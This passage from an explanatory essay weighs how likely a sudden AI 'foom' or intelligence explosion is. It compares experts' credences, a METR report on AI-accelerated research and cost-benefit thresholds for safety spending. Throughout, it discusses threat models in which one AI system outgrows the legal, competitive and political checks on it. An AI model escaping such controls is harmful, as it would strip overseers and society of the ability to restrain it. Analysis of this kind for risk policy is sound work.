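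Leaving out company staff would matter, because they seem to think differently. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company staff see the newest systems, so they may know more, but they have also chosen to work on a technology they expect to be enormously powerful. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 they interviewed came through personal contacts or recommendations, so the sample can show that this division exists but not how large it is.

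### Credences side by side

The people who have written most about takeoff have given numbers for different claims.

| Writer | Claim | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008 | One hand-coded AI goes suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful | under 1% |
| Greenblatt | A tiny team takes an unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of better-resourced groups | about 3% |
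| Greenblatt | A jump worth two years of progress before AI can do all AI research | about 10% |
| Christiano | The extreme takeoff Yudkowsky imagines | 10–20% |
| Christiano | World output doubles in one year with no earlier four-year doubling | about 30% |
| Yudkowsky, as Hanson estimated in 2008 | Hanson's claim in the top row | over 10% |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | An AI well above von Neumann's level fooms | no figure, but his "strong prediction" |

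Much of the apparent disagreement comes from estimating the probability of different claims. The estimates in Greenblatt's two rows, for example, differ by a factor of three. Only the estimate in the bottom row is high, and it assumes that the AI is already extraordinarily capable.

Real disagreement remains, though. An onlooker might consider three people equally well informed and find that they give foom probabilities of 90%, 15% and 1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 35%. Averaging the odds, by taking the cube root of their product, gives 20%. Statisticians disagree about which method is better, but neither gives a result near 90% or 1%.

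These numbers may already be out of date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects statements made within a few weeks of each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Christiano saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The article adds that even most people who worry about such risks expect them to be years away.

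The main new evidence was a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, on well-specified tests, the company's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic withheld the most important data as commercially sensitive. A sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

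We would expect a doubled pace early in an explosion, but also if AI were simply a very good research tool. If the finding were twice as likely in a world heading for foom as in one that isn't, someone at 15% should move to 26%. A factor of two is probably too high, because the report doesn't cover whether Anthropic's rivals have sped up just as much, and none of the three statements is about one project leaving the rest behind.

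### How sure do we need to be before acting?

*Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017) argues that law, competition, social norms and politics already keep most firms and governments under control, even though these are more powerful and smarter than any individual. Hanson saw no reason why the same methods shouldn't work for AI unless one system could quickly outgrow everyone else (foom). Apart from foom, he thought the main reason for society to worry now was a wish to keep future generations under the present one's control. A low estimate of the chance of foom could therefore make working on AI risk now much less valuable.

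Some people reject the premise that urgent work on AI risk requires high confidence in foom. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* points to Christiano, who didn't think foom highly likely but still thought the work urgent. There could be reasons to start early that are unrelated to foom, including a judgment that the warning signs have already appeared.

Hanson's argument is strongest on timing. Suppose that money spent once people have real examples of dangerous AI would do three times as much good as money spent today, provided there was still time to spend it. Waiting is better if the chance of having enough time is more than one in three. Someone who thinks all the danger comes from foom should put that chance close to zero and spend now. Waiting makes sense for someone who thinks only a tenth of the danger comes from foom, but only if the other dangers develop slowly enough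 to give warning.

More than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, doubt that they would. The estimate of 20 million AI researchers comes from their paper. According to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), they acknowledge that the effects of an intelligence explosion are uncertain, but warn that the opportunity to act may close once one begins. They ask governments to require reports on automated AI research, put independent auditors inside companies, find ways to restrain very rapid progress, and prepare to adapt to it.

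If a loss L has probability p, a precaution that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk pays for itself when p is above C/(rL). The table sets L at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. That figure is far too low for human extinction, so the true thresholds would be lower.

| Measure | Worthwhile if foom is more likely than |
|---|---|
| $10 billion of research and monitoring that removes a tenth of the risk | 0.1% |
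| The same spending, if it removes only a thousandth of the risk | 10% |
| A $10 trillion slowdown that halves the risk | 20% |

At Hanson's 1% probability of foom, the research is worth funding if it removes a tenth of the risk, so supporting it doesn't require high confidence in foom. Opposing it because foom is too unlikely requires much more certainty, since the probability has to be below 0.1%. Suppose foom is impossible if an argument against it is sound, and 10% likely if not. To bring the probability below 0.1%, the argument must be more than 99% likely to be sound.

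In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard calls this kind of calculation pseudo-rationalism, because the inputs are so subjective that someone can justify almost any policy with it. The table partly supports him, since a guess about how much the research helps changes its threshold a hundredfold. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a partial answer by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before the 1986 launch, engineers warned of disaster without good statistics to back them up, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing is also a choice, so we sometimes have to decide using only rough probabilities. The paper also addresses the worry that any large enough threat could justify anything, however improbable, and argues that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

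Existing rules for other dangers don't require high confidence before action either. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-governance frameworks classify a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and would normally require action to reduce it. A catastrophe in this sense can mean a million deaths, far fewer than Yudkowsky fears. Most estimates of the probability of foom don't include a date, so they can't be compared directly with a five-year limit. But a 15% estimate from a forecaster who expects the question to be settled by the early 2030s would exceed that limit.

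The case for more expensive measures depends on the exact credence. The $10 trillion slowdown in the table makes sense at 90%, doesn't at Hanson's credence, and is a close call at the top of Christiano's range. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth might be explosive, the median forecast may be of little use to decision-makers because the range of outcomes around it is so wide. Deciding on a slowdown requires knowing how likely the fast outcomes are, which the two sides have disagreed about since 2008.
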